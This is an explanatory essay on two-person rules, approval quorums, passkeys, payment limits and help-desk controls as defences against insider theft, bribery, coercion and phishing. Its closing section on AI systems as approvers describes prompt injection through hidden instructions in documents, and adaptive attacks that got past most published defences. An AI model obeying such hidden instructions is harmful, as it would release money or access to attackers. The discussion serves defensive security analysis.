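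Vetting might also help. One study in the analysis first sorted people by whether they tended to follow rules. Pairs of rule followers went 16% of the way to the most profitable lie, and pairs of rule breakers went 41%. An employer who could tell the two apart could form much safer pairs, though a spy could presumably pass the vetting by carefully following small rules.

On the other hand, guards might be more likely to cheat than these students, because an attacker could offer a guard thousands of times as much as the students earned. In games where partners decided one after the other, Leib and colleagues found that lying rose by 1.3 percentage points for each extra dollar the group could earn, though that rate can't sensibly be extended to $50,000.

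The experiments are better evidence that two people with a veto are not automatically independent. Horten's officials were independent only when they couldn't talk. Schikora's honest officials usually gave way to a corrupt partner, who had a second chance because the officials could change their minds after learning that they disagreed. The simplest remedy would be to have approvers record their decisions separately, and to make any refusal final or refer it to somebody outside the pair.

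This remedy can make deception easier. Nurses who could consult colleagues mostly refused a dangerous telephone order, and two approvers who never talk may both fall for a lie that a short conversation would have exposed. But consultation also gives a bribed approver a chance to win over an honest one. An approver with suspicions could instead consult someone who has no say in the decision and no share in the proceeds.

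The honest officials in Schikora's and Horten's games could refuse but had nobody to tell, which may be the largest difference between these games and a guarded site. A real guard can report both the briber and the partner. Leib, writing in *Scientific American*, suggests that employers could forgive wrongdoers who come forward. Each corrupt partner would then have to worry that the other will confess first.

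In the earlier example, a clerk with a 10% chance of losing $300,000 and a reluctance worth $20,000 would want a bribe of more than $50,000. If having a partner halved that reluctance, the price would fall to $40,000 per clerk. If the risk that the partner talks also raised the chance of getting caught to 20%, the price would be $70,000 per clerk, or $140,000 for the pair. Games with no risk of getting caught can measure only the fall in reluctance, so they probably understate how useful a second approver could be at a well-run site.

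## Two-person rules in service

The two-person rule, made famous by films as a way to stop one officer from starting a nuclear war, seems to have begun as a way to protect money. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, finds a clear early example in 1855, when a railway company carried gold worth £12,000 from London towards Paris. The safes had two locks, and the company kept one key in London and the other in the port of Folkestone so that nobody on the train could open them. A career criminal got a wax impression of the first key from an accomplice in the company. He made his own impression of the second, which a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard, and stole the gold during the journey.

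In 1904 a committee of American bankers recommended that two people be present whenever a vault was opened or closed. It also complained that attendants often handled both keys to a customer's deposit box, sometimes with the customer out of sight. The committee worried mainly about lawsuits, because a bank that could show it had been careful might not have to pay for what went missing.

Pedersen found no military documents on the two-person rule from before 1962. That year, President Kennedy's science adviser proposed locks for nuclear weapons to guard against threats including thieves, foreign powers and "an individual psychotic". In later versions of the locks, two people each set half of the code. Pedersen searched only open Western sources, so armies may well have used the rule earlier.

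### Launching a missile

The best-known two-person rule governs the Minuteman, a land-based American nuclear missile. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a former launch centre in South Dakota where two officers controlled ten missiles. With some details from other accounts, the steps are these:

1. The president, who alone can authorise a launch, gives the order. It reaches the officers as a coded message over a loudspeaker.
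2. Both officers compare the message with a code in a sealed envelope. The codes are in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one lock.
3. Each officer takes one of two launch keys and puts it into a separate console.
4. The officers read the launch codes aloud to each other, then turn their keys at the same moment. The switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both.
5. The two key turns count as one vote. The missiles launch only after a second vote from another launch centre or an airborne command post.

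A 2015 photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *MAF life* shows the two-lock safe still in use. Wiese writes in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article on the current missiles, that each officer has to turn switches as well as a key.

The distance between the switches makes the rule hard to break even if either officer misbehaves. An officer with a gun might still force the other to turn a key. The second vote protects against this because it comes from a crew somewhere else, whom the officer can't threaten.

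The designers also worried that a crew might refuse a genuine order. According to Wiese, several other crews can together override one that tries to block a launch. Launch crews therefore operate under a k-of-n rule in which any two crews can launch and no single crew can launch or block a launch.

### Orders that both officers believe

The procedure does little against a false order with the right codes. Both officers check the same message against the same kind of envelope, so if one has reason to accept it, the other officer, the second crew and any added third officer would too. Protection against a false order comes from the secrecy of the codes, which the NSA and the military's nuclear command supply, and from keeping the missile system off outside networks. Wiese quotes officers who are confident in both, but an Air Force article about its own missiles is unlikely to quote officers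 who aren't.

The officers also check only whether an order is genuine, not whether it is wise. In the 1970s Harold Hering, an Air Force major, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force discharged him. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can ask senior military leaders for advice, but they must then pass on and carry out the order. The two-person rule therefore applies only below the president. It stops a rogue officer from launching a missile, but it wouldn't stop a president deceived about an incoming attack from ordering a launch.

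### Thefts by insiders

At most guarded sites, theft is the more likely danger, and the thieves often work there. The nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn and the political scientist Scott Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the other cases, someone took loose material and nobody noticed it was missing, which also suggests an insider.

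Few cases are known, but counting the undetected ones would probably strengthen this finding, because an insider may leave no trace, while outsiders who break into a nuclear site tend to leave evidence such as a hole in a fence. Leonid Smirnov, who had worked for many years at a Russian nuclear plant, stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992, a little at a time over several months. A colleague who had to be present whenever he handled the material would have had many chances to notice the thefts.

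The colleague might be a thief too, even if the colleague is a guard. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of guarded non-nuclear sites in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts, so employers shouldn't treat guards as a separate, trustworthy group who watch everybody else. The figure doesn't show that guards are less honest than other staff, because they may have made up a large part of the workforce or had the best opportunities to steal.

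Conspiracies between insiders made up about 10% of the crimes in the same database. In a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, most called a single insider a highly credible threat, but none said the same of a group of insiders. Yet in 1998 a group of insiders at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons sites tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

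Under a two-person rule, conspiracies of insiders should make up more than 10% of the remaining thefts, because some insiders who can no longer steal alone will give up and others will look for a partner. The 10% figure is therefore weaker support for the rule than it might seem, even though the other 90% of the crimes did not involve such a conspiracy.

### The Northern Bank robbery

A gang can also defeat a two-person rule by coercing both people. Two managers had to work together to open the vault of the Northern Bank in Belfast. On the evening of 19 December 2004, armed men took over the home of Chris Ward, a bank official, and held his family. They drove Ward to the house of his supervisor, Kevin McMullan, where other members of the gang had got in by dressing as police officers. The gang took McMullan's wife away.

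The next day both men went to work as instructed. They waited until their colleagues had left at six, then let the gang in. The robbers took £26.5 million over about two hours. Prosecutors later charged Ward, alleging that he had taken part willingly and that his family's kidnapping was a sham. He denied it, and a court acquitted him in 2008.

Sharing control of a safe between two managers usually protects their families, because robbers who need both managers gain little by taking one family hostage. The British bank managers in Ross Anderson's study understood this. The Northern Bank gang, however, took two families hostage. This required more men and more planning, so the rule made the robbery harder, but it didn't make the managers' decisions independent. The same gang threatened both managers, and each had to consider what refusing might do to the other's family.

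In the 1983 Brink's-Mat robbery near Heathrow, an insider told the gang which two guards held the keys and parts of the combination to the vault. The robbers forced both guards to cooperate by pouring flammable liquid over them, and stole three tons of gold. *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials* (Bunn, 2017) quotes a Sandia study which found that coerced insiders were "by far the most common type" in a database of multimillion-dollar thefts from guarded sites and shipments. This may not be true of ordinary thefts, since robbers presumably don't go to so much trouble for a few thousand dollars.

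Vetting is a poor defence against coercion. In the historical documents that Pedersen reviewed, employers wanted honest, prudent and intelligent people to guard valuables, but even an honest person may give in to a threat against their family. Keeping the second person out of the robbers' reach is more useful. Pedersen describes advice to American credit unions that one employee enter the building in the morning while another watches from outside. If the first doesn't come out within an agreed time and give the all-clear, the second calls the police.

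### When extra guards make a site less safe

Sagan argued in 2004 that hiring more guards in response to a theft can backfire, and he and Bunn repeat the warning in their guide. One reason is that any new guard may be a thief. If each guard has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is dishonest is about 5% with five guards and 39% with fifty.

If any guard can open the store alone, each new guard is another possible thief. But if two must open it together, a dishonest guard still needs a dishonest partner, and the chance that a randomly chosen pair are both dishonest is only 1 in 10,000. Sagan's warning therefore applies much more strongly to adding guards who can open the store alone than to adding guards whose agreement is needed to open it.

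In 1984 Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, received death threats after sending troops against Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar. Officials posted extra security staff at her residence, mainly to stop an attack from outside. Other officials suggested moving her Sikh guards to the outer perimeter, but she refused for political reasons. Two of her Sikh bodyguards, one a long-serving favourite and the other newly added, conspired and assassinated her. Each bodyguard was armed and could get close to her, so adding one to watch another also added a possible assassin.

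Another of Sagan's reasons is that people work less carefully when they think somebody else is checking. Before the army psychiatrist Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, FBI-led teams in San Diego and Washington each wrongly believed that the other was monitoring his emails with a suspected terrorist. Sagan also argued that extra protection can make managers overconfident, so they take risks they would otherwise avoid.

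Airlines have had a similar argument about the cockpit. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew an airliner into the French Alps, killing everyone on board. Canadian and American regulators soon required two people in the cockpit at all times, and the European regulator recommended it. Under this rule, a flight attendant usually comes in when a pilot goes to the toilet. European pilots objected that the rule gave access to people who had been vetted less and couldn't fly the plane, and by 2017 German airlines had dropped it. An attendant might not be able to stop a suicidal pilot, though having to attack somebody first could deter the pilot.

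### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025 thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, although several people had to approve the transaction. Staff thought they were making a routine transfer out of a cold wallet, whose keys are normally kept offline. They prepared and checked it on a website run by another company, Safe.

The attackers, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the website. When Bybit's staff used it, they saw the transfer they expected, but their signing devices received an instruction to replace the program that controlled the wallet. The devices did not display this instruction in an easily understood form. The signers approved it one after another, ending with the chief executive, and the attackers used their new program to empty the wallet.

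This was a common-cause failure, the kind that in theory limits what a second approver adds. The signers were different people with different keys, but they all relied on one website to show them what they were signing. Whoever controlled the website could therefore deceive them all, even if none of them was careless, greedy or frightened. More signers looking at the same page would have added almost no protection, but one who decoded the instruction on a separate computer, with software from a different company, might have stopped the theft.

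The rule still protected Bybit against a single dishonest signer. In the October 2026 theft from Binance, by contrast, the thieves sent their orders to a service that signed withdrawals without a person's approval. Approvals can be useful despite the failure at Bybit, but a company that counts only its signers may badly overestimate how many checks it has.

### The internet's root key

A better arrangement protects the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a computer can detect a forged address. These signatures form a chain that starts with the root key. An attacker able to use that key could make forged addresses look genuine.

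ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites in the United States. About four times a year, people gather at one site for a "key ceremony". At least three of the seven outside volunteers assigned to the site must take part, because they control access to the smartcards that activate the device. If all the devices failed, ICANN could recover the key from an encrypted backup, but only with at least five holders of another set of cards. Pedersen notes that ICANN deliberately chose its volunteers from around the world.

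Everyone follows a written script, an auditor attends, and ICANN streams the event online so anybody can watch. Before the device signs anything, a representative of the company that requested the signatures reads out a fingerprint of the request, and the people in the room compare it with the one on the screen. An attacker who altered the screen would also have to alter the company's copy, or the fingerprints wouldn't match, whereas Bybit's signers had no comparable check.

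The quorum can make a ceremony hard to hold. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed one by several days. Two months later the pandemic stopped the volunteers from travelling, so some of them sent their keys to ICANN's staff and watched by video. In principle, the staff could then have acted without them, but many people would have seen it.

Nobody appears to have misused the root key, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the method works, since nobody knows how many people have seriously tried. The method would also be hard to copy at a help desk. Ceremonies can take hours because they are rare, and the participants know months ahead what they will sign.

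### The NSA after Snowden

The NSA needed a two-person rule for routine work. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contract system administrator at the agency, leaked a large number of secret documents. System administrators can read, copy and change almost anything on the systems they manage. Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* reports that Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told Congress that it had at least 1,000 such administrators. Days later he announced a two-man rule, under which access to sensitive material would require two people with separate credentials.

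Requiring administrators to work in pairs could be expensive. If each of 1,000 administrators spent two hours a day on work that needed a partner, the partners would spend 2,000 hours a day, which is a full day's work for 250 people. Reducing the number of administrators would save money and leave fewer people to bribe or deceive. The technology company Unisys once found that it had more than 100 administrators for its Microsoft systems, and eventually managed with fewer than 15.

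A partner who watches an expert type commands may not understand them. Pedersen describes a system that avoids this problem, designed by the computer scientists Potter, Bellovin and Nieh. Two administrators separately make the same change on copies of a system, and the change takes effect only if the results match. Each administrator has to do the work, so neither can simply click "approve". When the researchers asked users to install a backdoor, each chose a different method or place, so the system detected them all. It would not have detected two administrators who had agreed on a method beforehand, and doing everything twice is slow.

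### Casinos and drug factories

Casino managers are unusually frank about theft by staff. For *Preventing Insider Theft*, Bunn and Glynn (2013) interviewed security managers at several American casinos and drug companies. The casino managers assumed that some threat was always present and that dealers, cashiers and waitresses might well be thieves. One said that rejecting everyone with a questionable past would mean turning down 90% of job applicants in Las Vegas.

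The casinos therefore control what staff can do with the money. A cashier and a security employee must agree before either enters the vault. Whenever cash or chips move, both the person delivering them and the person receiving them sign for the amount. Cameras cover the vault and the counting room, and the people who monitor the cameras don't report to the casino's general manager. Typically, a cashier and a state gaming commission employee count the money together. They have different bosses and may hardly know each other, which should make a conspiracy harder to start. This fits the bribery experiments, in which officials who could talk to each other were much more likely to accept a bribe together.

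Drug companies use many of the same controls. At factories making one widely abused medicine, two people open the vault, weigh out the active ingredient and take it to the production line, where staff weigh it again. But the companies' managers relied more on trust, and those at distribution centres in particular stressed that most of their staff were licensed professionals who would lose their licences if they stole. Bunn and Glynn doubt that this is much protection, because doctors and nurses face similar penalties and some still steal drugs.

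Bunn and Glynn think that casino staff who know they are constantly watched probably feel less loyalty and are less likely to report security weaknesses. Casinos also tolerate small losses, and managers said a cashier could probably take a few hundred dollars a day unnoticed. A nuclear site can't tolerate small losses, because repeated thefts could add up to enough material for a bomb.

Some nuclear sites have separated their staff in similar ways. At Pantex, an American nuclear weapons plant, the operations staff held the key to one lock on a warhead bunker and the security staff held the key to the other. Moon's *Russian-American Cooperation on Personnel Reliability* describes stricter rules in Russia. Two people worked on a warhead while a supervisor watched them both, and guards arriving with a train passed documents to the site's own guards through bulletproof glass. Both groups of guards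 had clearance to be near the warheads, but the Russians didn't want them to plan a theft together.

### Costs and skipped checks

The financial cost can be low. Lyman (2013), in *The NRC and Nuclear Terrorism*, reports that staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees civilian nuclear sites, wanted two people present whenever anyone handled sensitive nuclear material. They estimated this would cost $165,000 at the three most sensitive plants and about $550,000 at eight others. The companies objected, and in 2013 the commissioners asked for a cost-benefit analysis of the rule, which the staff then postponed indefinitely.

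Lyman, who works on nuclear safety for a campaigning organisation, considers the benefits self-evident and thinks they can't sensibly be calculated, but a rough calculation is possible. If the theft of enough material for a bomb would eventually cause $100 billion of damage, spending $165,000 is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a theft by more than about 1 in 600,000. That reduction seems likely, but Lyman's doubt is partly justified, because no experiment could measure such a small change in the risk.

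The two-person rule also has drawbacks that aren't financial. Military biologists have argued that a second person in a laboratory takes up scarce space and may be exposed to dangerous germs for no scientific reason. A Pentagon advisory panel found that the rule could hurt morale by treating everyone "as a suspect", though it also thought the rule might help against insiders. Many laboratories prefer cameras, which don't put anyone at risk, but somebody has to watch the video, and a camera can't physically stop a scientist.

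Delay and boredom encourage people to skip checks. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian institute with two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, on the way to a nuclear store. Every Thursday, work in the building next door set off the more sensitive American detector, so the staff turned it off for the day. Someone planning a theft could have waited for Thursday. Guards in Russia and the United States have also slept on duty and switched off alarms they were tired of investigating.

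Even an alert person can get used to seeing what they expect. Moon recalls that two members of a Russian delegation secretly swapped identity tags during a visit to an American submarine base in 2001 to show that security depends on people. The contractor checking the photographs let both through. The Americans drew their guns, stopped the demonstration and never invited the Russians back to such a base.

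The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends that people working in pairs swap roles regularly, to keep them from becoming complacent. The US Air Force also requires both people near a nuclear weapon to know the task well enough to spot a wrong or unauthorised action. This makes the rule more expensive, because the second person has to be another expert, but a partner without that knowledge could watch sabotage happen and not recognise it.

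### Counting thefts that never happened

An employee who decides not to steal because a colleague will be there leaves no record, so the recorded cases of two-person rules are mostly failures. If 100 employees would have stolen from a group of vaults when alone, and a two-person rule stopped 95 of them, investigators would find five thefts, all from vaults with the rule. They might wrongly conclude that the rule doesn't work.

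A long period without failures is not conclusive either. No missile crew is known to have launched a nuclear weapon without authority in more than 60 years. That record doesn't rule out a risk as high as 5% a year, because at that rate there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance of no launch in 60 years. Other evidence, such as the need for several people in different places to take part, suggests that the risk is much lower. But the record also doesn't show how much is due to the two-person rule and how much to vetting, secret codes and the fact that very few officers want to start a nuclear war.

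Tests could help, but guards behave differently when they know about them. Surprise tests would be more realistic, but guards might shoot the testers. At Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium, the guard company got top marks in mock attacks and earned $2.2 million in bonuses. Investigators later found that managers had told the guards up to three weeks beforehand which buildings the mock attackers would target. In 2012 three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at the same site and hammered on the wall of the uranium store before anyone stopped them.

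Comparing losses before and after a change in the rules is more practical. The British bank whose losses rose tenfold after it abolished dual control over cards and PINs provides some of the best evidence that such rules work, even though it made several changes at once. Banks and casinos have enough small thefts to make these comparisons, and could introduce a rule at randomly chosen branches first. Nuclear sites have too few thefts, so most of their evidence has to come from places where thefts are smaller and more common.

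## Safeguards that take the decision away from the person

A second approver still has to judge whether a request is proper, and an attacker may fool both approvers. Some safeguards require less judgment from people. The most successful is a login method that protects users even when they believe the attacker's story.

### A login that users can't give away

The method uses either a security key, a small device that plugs into a computer, or a passkey, which usually does the same job on a phone or laptop. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard behind both, begins with registration. The user logs in to the genuine site in some other way, and the device creates a pair of cryptographic keys for that site alone. The site stores the public key with the user's account, and the private key normally stays on the device. Each later login then works like this:

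1. The site sends the browser a new random number, called a challenge.
2. The browser passes this to the device, along with the address of the site it is really connected to.
3. The device looks for a private key that it created for that site.
4. The user approves the login, for example with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint.
5. The device signs data that include the challenge and the address.
6. The site checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the challenge and address are correct.

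An attacker might lure a user of example.com to a perfect copy at examp1e.com, with a digit in place of the letter l. Even if the user doesn't notice, the browser passes the address examp1e.com to the device, which has no key for it. The device therefore can't sign a challenge that the attacker forwards from the genuine site. Even if a faulty device signed anyway, the signature would cover the wrong address and the genuine site should reject it. The attacker also can't talk the user into reading out the private key, because the device doesn't reveal it even to its owner.

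A temporary code from a text message or phone app gives much less protection, because the user can type it into a fake site, which passes it to the real one within seconds. NIST, the US standards agency, so doesn't count typed codes as phishing-resistant. Its definition requires a login to protect the user's secrets "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". When a login meets that definition, a brilliant fake website works no better at this step than a crude one, so the login comes close to being an intelligence-independent defence.

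Passkeys' resistance to phishing depends on the user's equipment. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, built two attacks on them. One used a corrupted device that generated keys the attacker already knew. The other changed the browser's list of trusted authorities so that a false site could pass as the genuine one. Both attacks required much more effort than an ordinary phishing email, and Berladskyy and Aßmuth concluded that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true".

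The method does little against bribery or coercion, because an employee can log in properly and then let somebody else use the computer.

### Twilio and Cloudflare

In the summer of 2022, attackers sent very similar text messages to staff at two American technology companies, Twilio and Cloudflare. Twilio sends texts and login codes for other businesses, and Cloudflare protects websites and company networks. The attackers' messages linked to copies of each company's login page.

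Cloudflare (2022) reported that at least 76 employees got phishing texts within a minute on 20 July, and that three of them typed their passwords into a false login page. The page immediately forwarded the passwords to the attackers and also asked for a temporary code, but Cloudflare didn't use such codes. It had used only phishing-resistant second factors since February 2021, and every employee had a security key. The attackers tried the stolen passwords and could not get in.

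According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the attackers sent hundreds of texts to current and former Twilio employees from mid-July, and some employees typed in their passwords. The attackers got into internal tools and reached data from 209 of Twilio's more than 270,000 customers. They also got into the accounts of 93 people who used Authy, Twilio's app for login codes, which had roughly 75 million users, and registered extra devices to those accounts. Twilio discovered the break-in on 4 August and last saw the attackers active on 9 August. It then gave all its employees security keys.

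The companies also differed in other ways. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the texts almost at once, and within three minutes the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the false site. Twilio seems to have faced a longer campaign. *Detecting Scatter Swine*, by Okta, the company whose login pages the attackers copied, describes the attackers repeatedly targeting the same organisations with several false sites within hours. Twilio didn't publish the number of employees who fell for the texts, so nobody can compare the two workforces. Cloudflare also sells some of the products it credits with stopping the attack.

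Cloudflare's login records are better evidence. They include attempts that used the correct password but failed because the attackers lacked the key. About 4% of the employees known to have received the texts gave away a password, so Cloudflare was not relying on unusually wary staff. The records can't show how far the attackers would have got if Cloudflare had not required keys, but the attackers had evidently prepared for a company that used typed codes.

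The Twilio break-in also affected users of Signal, a messaging app that sent its registration codes through Twilio. Signal's *Twilio Incident* says that the attackers could have tried to register any of 1,900 phone numbers to another device, and that one user reported this had happened. Signal keeps no copy of old messages, so the attackers still couldn't read them and couldn't have obtained them by bribing Signal's staff.

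### Limits, lists, delays and call-backs

A secure login doesn't stop an employee from paying a fraudster, as the finance worker at Arup did. Organisations can restrict what staff do after logging in, and each restriction works better against some attacks than others.

| Safeguard | What it helps to stop | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on amounts | Large losses through deception, bribery or coercion | Repeated small thefts |
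| List of approved destinations | Payments to a stranger, whatever the operator's reason | Adding the thief to the list; dishonest suppliers |
| Forced delay | Deception that someone discovers in time; quick robberies | Fraud that nobody notices; patient kidnappers; bribed staff who hide the payment |
| Call-back to a known number | Impersonation | Bribed or coerced staff; stolen phone numbers |
| Rules inside signing hardware | Forbidden orders, even if the operator is deceived, bribed or coerced | Thefts that obey the rules; malicious updates |

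A limit on single payments might have done little at Arup, where the worker sent HK$200 million in 15 transfers averaging about HK$13 million. A daily limit of HK$5 million would have kept the loss to about HK$35 million over the week or so before the fraud was discovered. An attacker can take at most the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone notices, so halving the time to discovery reduces the maximum loss as much as halving the limit.

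Limits can also make a bribe not worth paying. The clerk in the earlier example wanted more than $50,000 to take part in a theft. If a daily limit and a check the next morning cap the theft at $20,000, the attacker would lose money by paying the bribe, even though the clerk is no more honest than before.

Lists of approved destinations suit a company that pays the same 200 suppliers every month. They are much less useful for customer withdrawals at a cryptocurrency exchange, because customers need to send money to addresses the exchange has never seen.

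A delay is useful only if someone spots the problem in time. Holding Arup's payments for 24 hours might have changed nothing, because the worker didn't ask head office until later. A few hours' delay would probably have helped Binance more, since its staff were investigating while the thieves were still taking money. Against coercion, a delay forces robbers to wait with their hostages. The Northern Bank gang held two families overnight, so an extra hour would hardly have deterred them. Banks should also tell people about time locks, because a robber who doesn't believe the lock is real may hurt the manager who can't open it.

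A call-back has to use a number from a record that the caller can't change. It also depends on the clerk making the call, and a bribed clerk can claim to have made it. Software could place the call and hold the payment until the right person confirms it, though that person might be acting under threat.

Rules inside signing hardware are the strictest of these safeguards. The device that holds the key checks each order before signing it, and might block transfers of more than $1 million a day or payments to an address that isn't on its list. At Bybit, a device with a rule against replacing the wallet's program would have rejected the order, however many people had approved it.

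### Who can change the rules

All of these rules need exceptions or updates. Employees lose their keys, companies find new suppliers, and a wallet's program sometimes has to be replaced. Whoever can make these changes becomes a target. If an attacker can get a $10,000 limit raised with a phone call, the limit adds little more work for the attacker than making the call.

The people behind the 2022 texts seem to have moved in this direction. According to Twilio's report, researchers called them "0ktapus" and "Scatter Swine". CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, lists both as names for the group in its title. According to the advisory's July 2025 update, the group had begun with broad phishing campaigns but now made several calls to staff and help desks. It learned what a password reset required, gathered those details about a particular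 employee, and then persuaded the help desk to reset the employee's password or move the second login step to a device the group controlled.

The cleaning-products company Clorox says something similar happened to it in August 2023. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* describes the company's $380 million claim against Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. Clorox alleges that an agent repeatedly reset an employee's password and second login step without checking who was calling, and changed the phone number that received login codes. Cognizant says it reasonably performed a narrow help-desk service and that Clorox's own security was inept.

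Clorox's procedure required agents to use an identity-checking tool or, if that was unavailable, to ask for the caller's username and manager's name. If Clorox's account is right, the agent could ignore the procedure because it was only an instruction. Software that blocked password resets until the tool had confirmed the caller's identity would have taken that choice away from the agent. The fallback questions would still have been weak, because an attacker can often find out a manager's name.

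Attackers can also target the registration of a key. *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises* (Jadhav, 2026) describes a campaign that tricked people into authorising access with fake requests to set up a passkey. *New Phishing Toolkit Uses Passkeys to Maintain Access After Password Resets* (Townsend, 2026) describes a phishing kit that can add the attacker's own passkey to a victim's account, where it keeps working after the victim changes the password. The cryptography then protects the attacker's login as reliably as it would protect the victim's. Similarly, a North Korean worker hired under a false name may get a genuine security key on the first day.

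NIST tries to make it harder to change the keys on an account. To add a new key, users generally have to log in at the highest security level the account already supports, or at the new key's level if that is lower. The service must also notify them separately, so that a victim has a chance to object. Someone who has lost every key may have to use a saved recovery code, get a code through a trusted contact, or prove their identity again. For accounts with the strictest checks, the service must compare the person's face or another biometric with a record made at an earlier supervised meeting.

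An impostor would find that much harder than answering questions on the phone. But it still relies on the discretion of the official who checked the person's documents at the first meeting. Moving the discretion to this earlier stage is useful because an official who sees each person once can check more carefully than a help-desk worker with a queue of callers.

Organisations can also make it easier to tighten a rule than to loosen it. For example, any member of a payments team could lower the payment limit immediately, while raising it could require a two-day wait, notice to the whole team, and k-of-n approval. An attacker who fooled one employee could then disrupt payments but would find it much harder to steal.

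### The cost of removing overrides

An organisation could end this regress by making a rule that nobody can change, but then nobody could correct a mistake or help someone who had lost a key. The W3C standard warns that people who register only one key may lose access to their account if they lose the key, and recommends registering several.

Spare keys also make impostors easier to spot. Suppose 1,000 employees each have a 5% chance of losing any given key in a year. With one key each, about 50 employees a year will need the help desk to let them back in. If they each have two keys and lose them independently, only two or three will. If one impostor also calls each year, the chance that any given caller is the impostor rises from about 2% to nearly 30%. The help desk can then reasonably ask every caller to come in person.

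NIST generally allows at most 100 failed login attempts in a row before a service must disable the login method used. Against a random six-digit code, 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. NIST chose this number to balance the risk of a lucky guess against the number of people who would need to recover their accounts.

The programmer Stefan Thomas lost the password to an encrypted drive holding the keys to 7,002 bitcoin. The drive allowed only ten guesses before locking him out permanently. By January 2021 he had used eight, and the bitcoin were worth more than $200 million. No help desk could open the drive, so a thief couldn't have talked one into doing it, but Thomas couldn't turn to one either.

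A strict lock can also lead to deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted stronger cockpit doors to keep hijackers out. On many airliners, crew outside could enter an emergency code if the pilots were unconscious, but a pilot inside could block entry in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal the code. This protected against coercion, but it also let one person inside keep everyone else out, as the Germanwings co-pilot did to his captain before deliberately crashing the plane.

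Inconvenient rules can also lead staff to make their own overrides. *Your frontline workers have a workaround for that MFA prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey finding that difficult logins lead frontline workers to share credentials and try to get around the second login step. Unlike a password on a note beside the till, an official override can keep a record of who used it.

### AI systems as approvers

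Another way to take the decision away from a person is to give it to an AI system. The system has no use for a bribe and no family to threaten. It can also check the thousandth request of the day as thoroughly as the first. But an attacker can still bribe or threaten the administrators who write its instructions.

The system can also be misled by what it reads. A forged invoice may look as convincing to an AI system as to a clerk. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email or document that the system processes, which is called prompt injection. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar manipulation. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Newer systems may do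 better, but the result shows that a system can pass a fixed set of tests and still fail against an attacker who adapts.

An attacker may also be able to make far more attempts against an AI system than against a person. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker who sent 20,000 independent variations would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. A clerk would probably become suspicious after a few strange requests, but an AI system that handles each request separately needs another program to count them. An attacker who has a copy of the same model can test most of the attempts on it, where the defender can't see them.

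Using several copies of one model as separate approvers would add little, because the same hidden instruction might fool them all. Pairing an AI system with a person works better, because a trick aimed at one, such as a hidden instruction for the AI or an angry phone call for the person, may not affect the other. Suppose the person wrongly approves 5% of an attacker's requests and the AI wrongly approves 20%. If their errors were independent, both would approve only 1% of the requests. The figure would be higher if both relied on the same forged invoice.

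The AI system's permissions also matter. If it can only refuse or delay payments that a person has approved, fooling it removes one check but doesn't release money. If it can approve payments alone, an attacker needs to fool only the AI. Broad access to other systems adds a further risk. At Binance, the attackers used an internal AI tool to help them take control of two more computers. An organisation that lets an AI system approve payments can still keep the daily limit and the list of destinations in separate hardware, where the AI can't change them.
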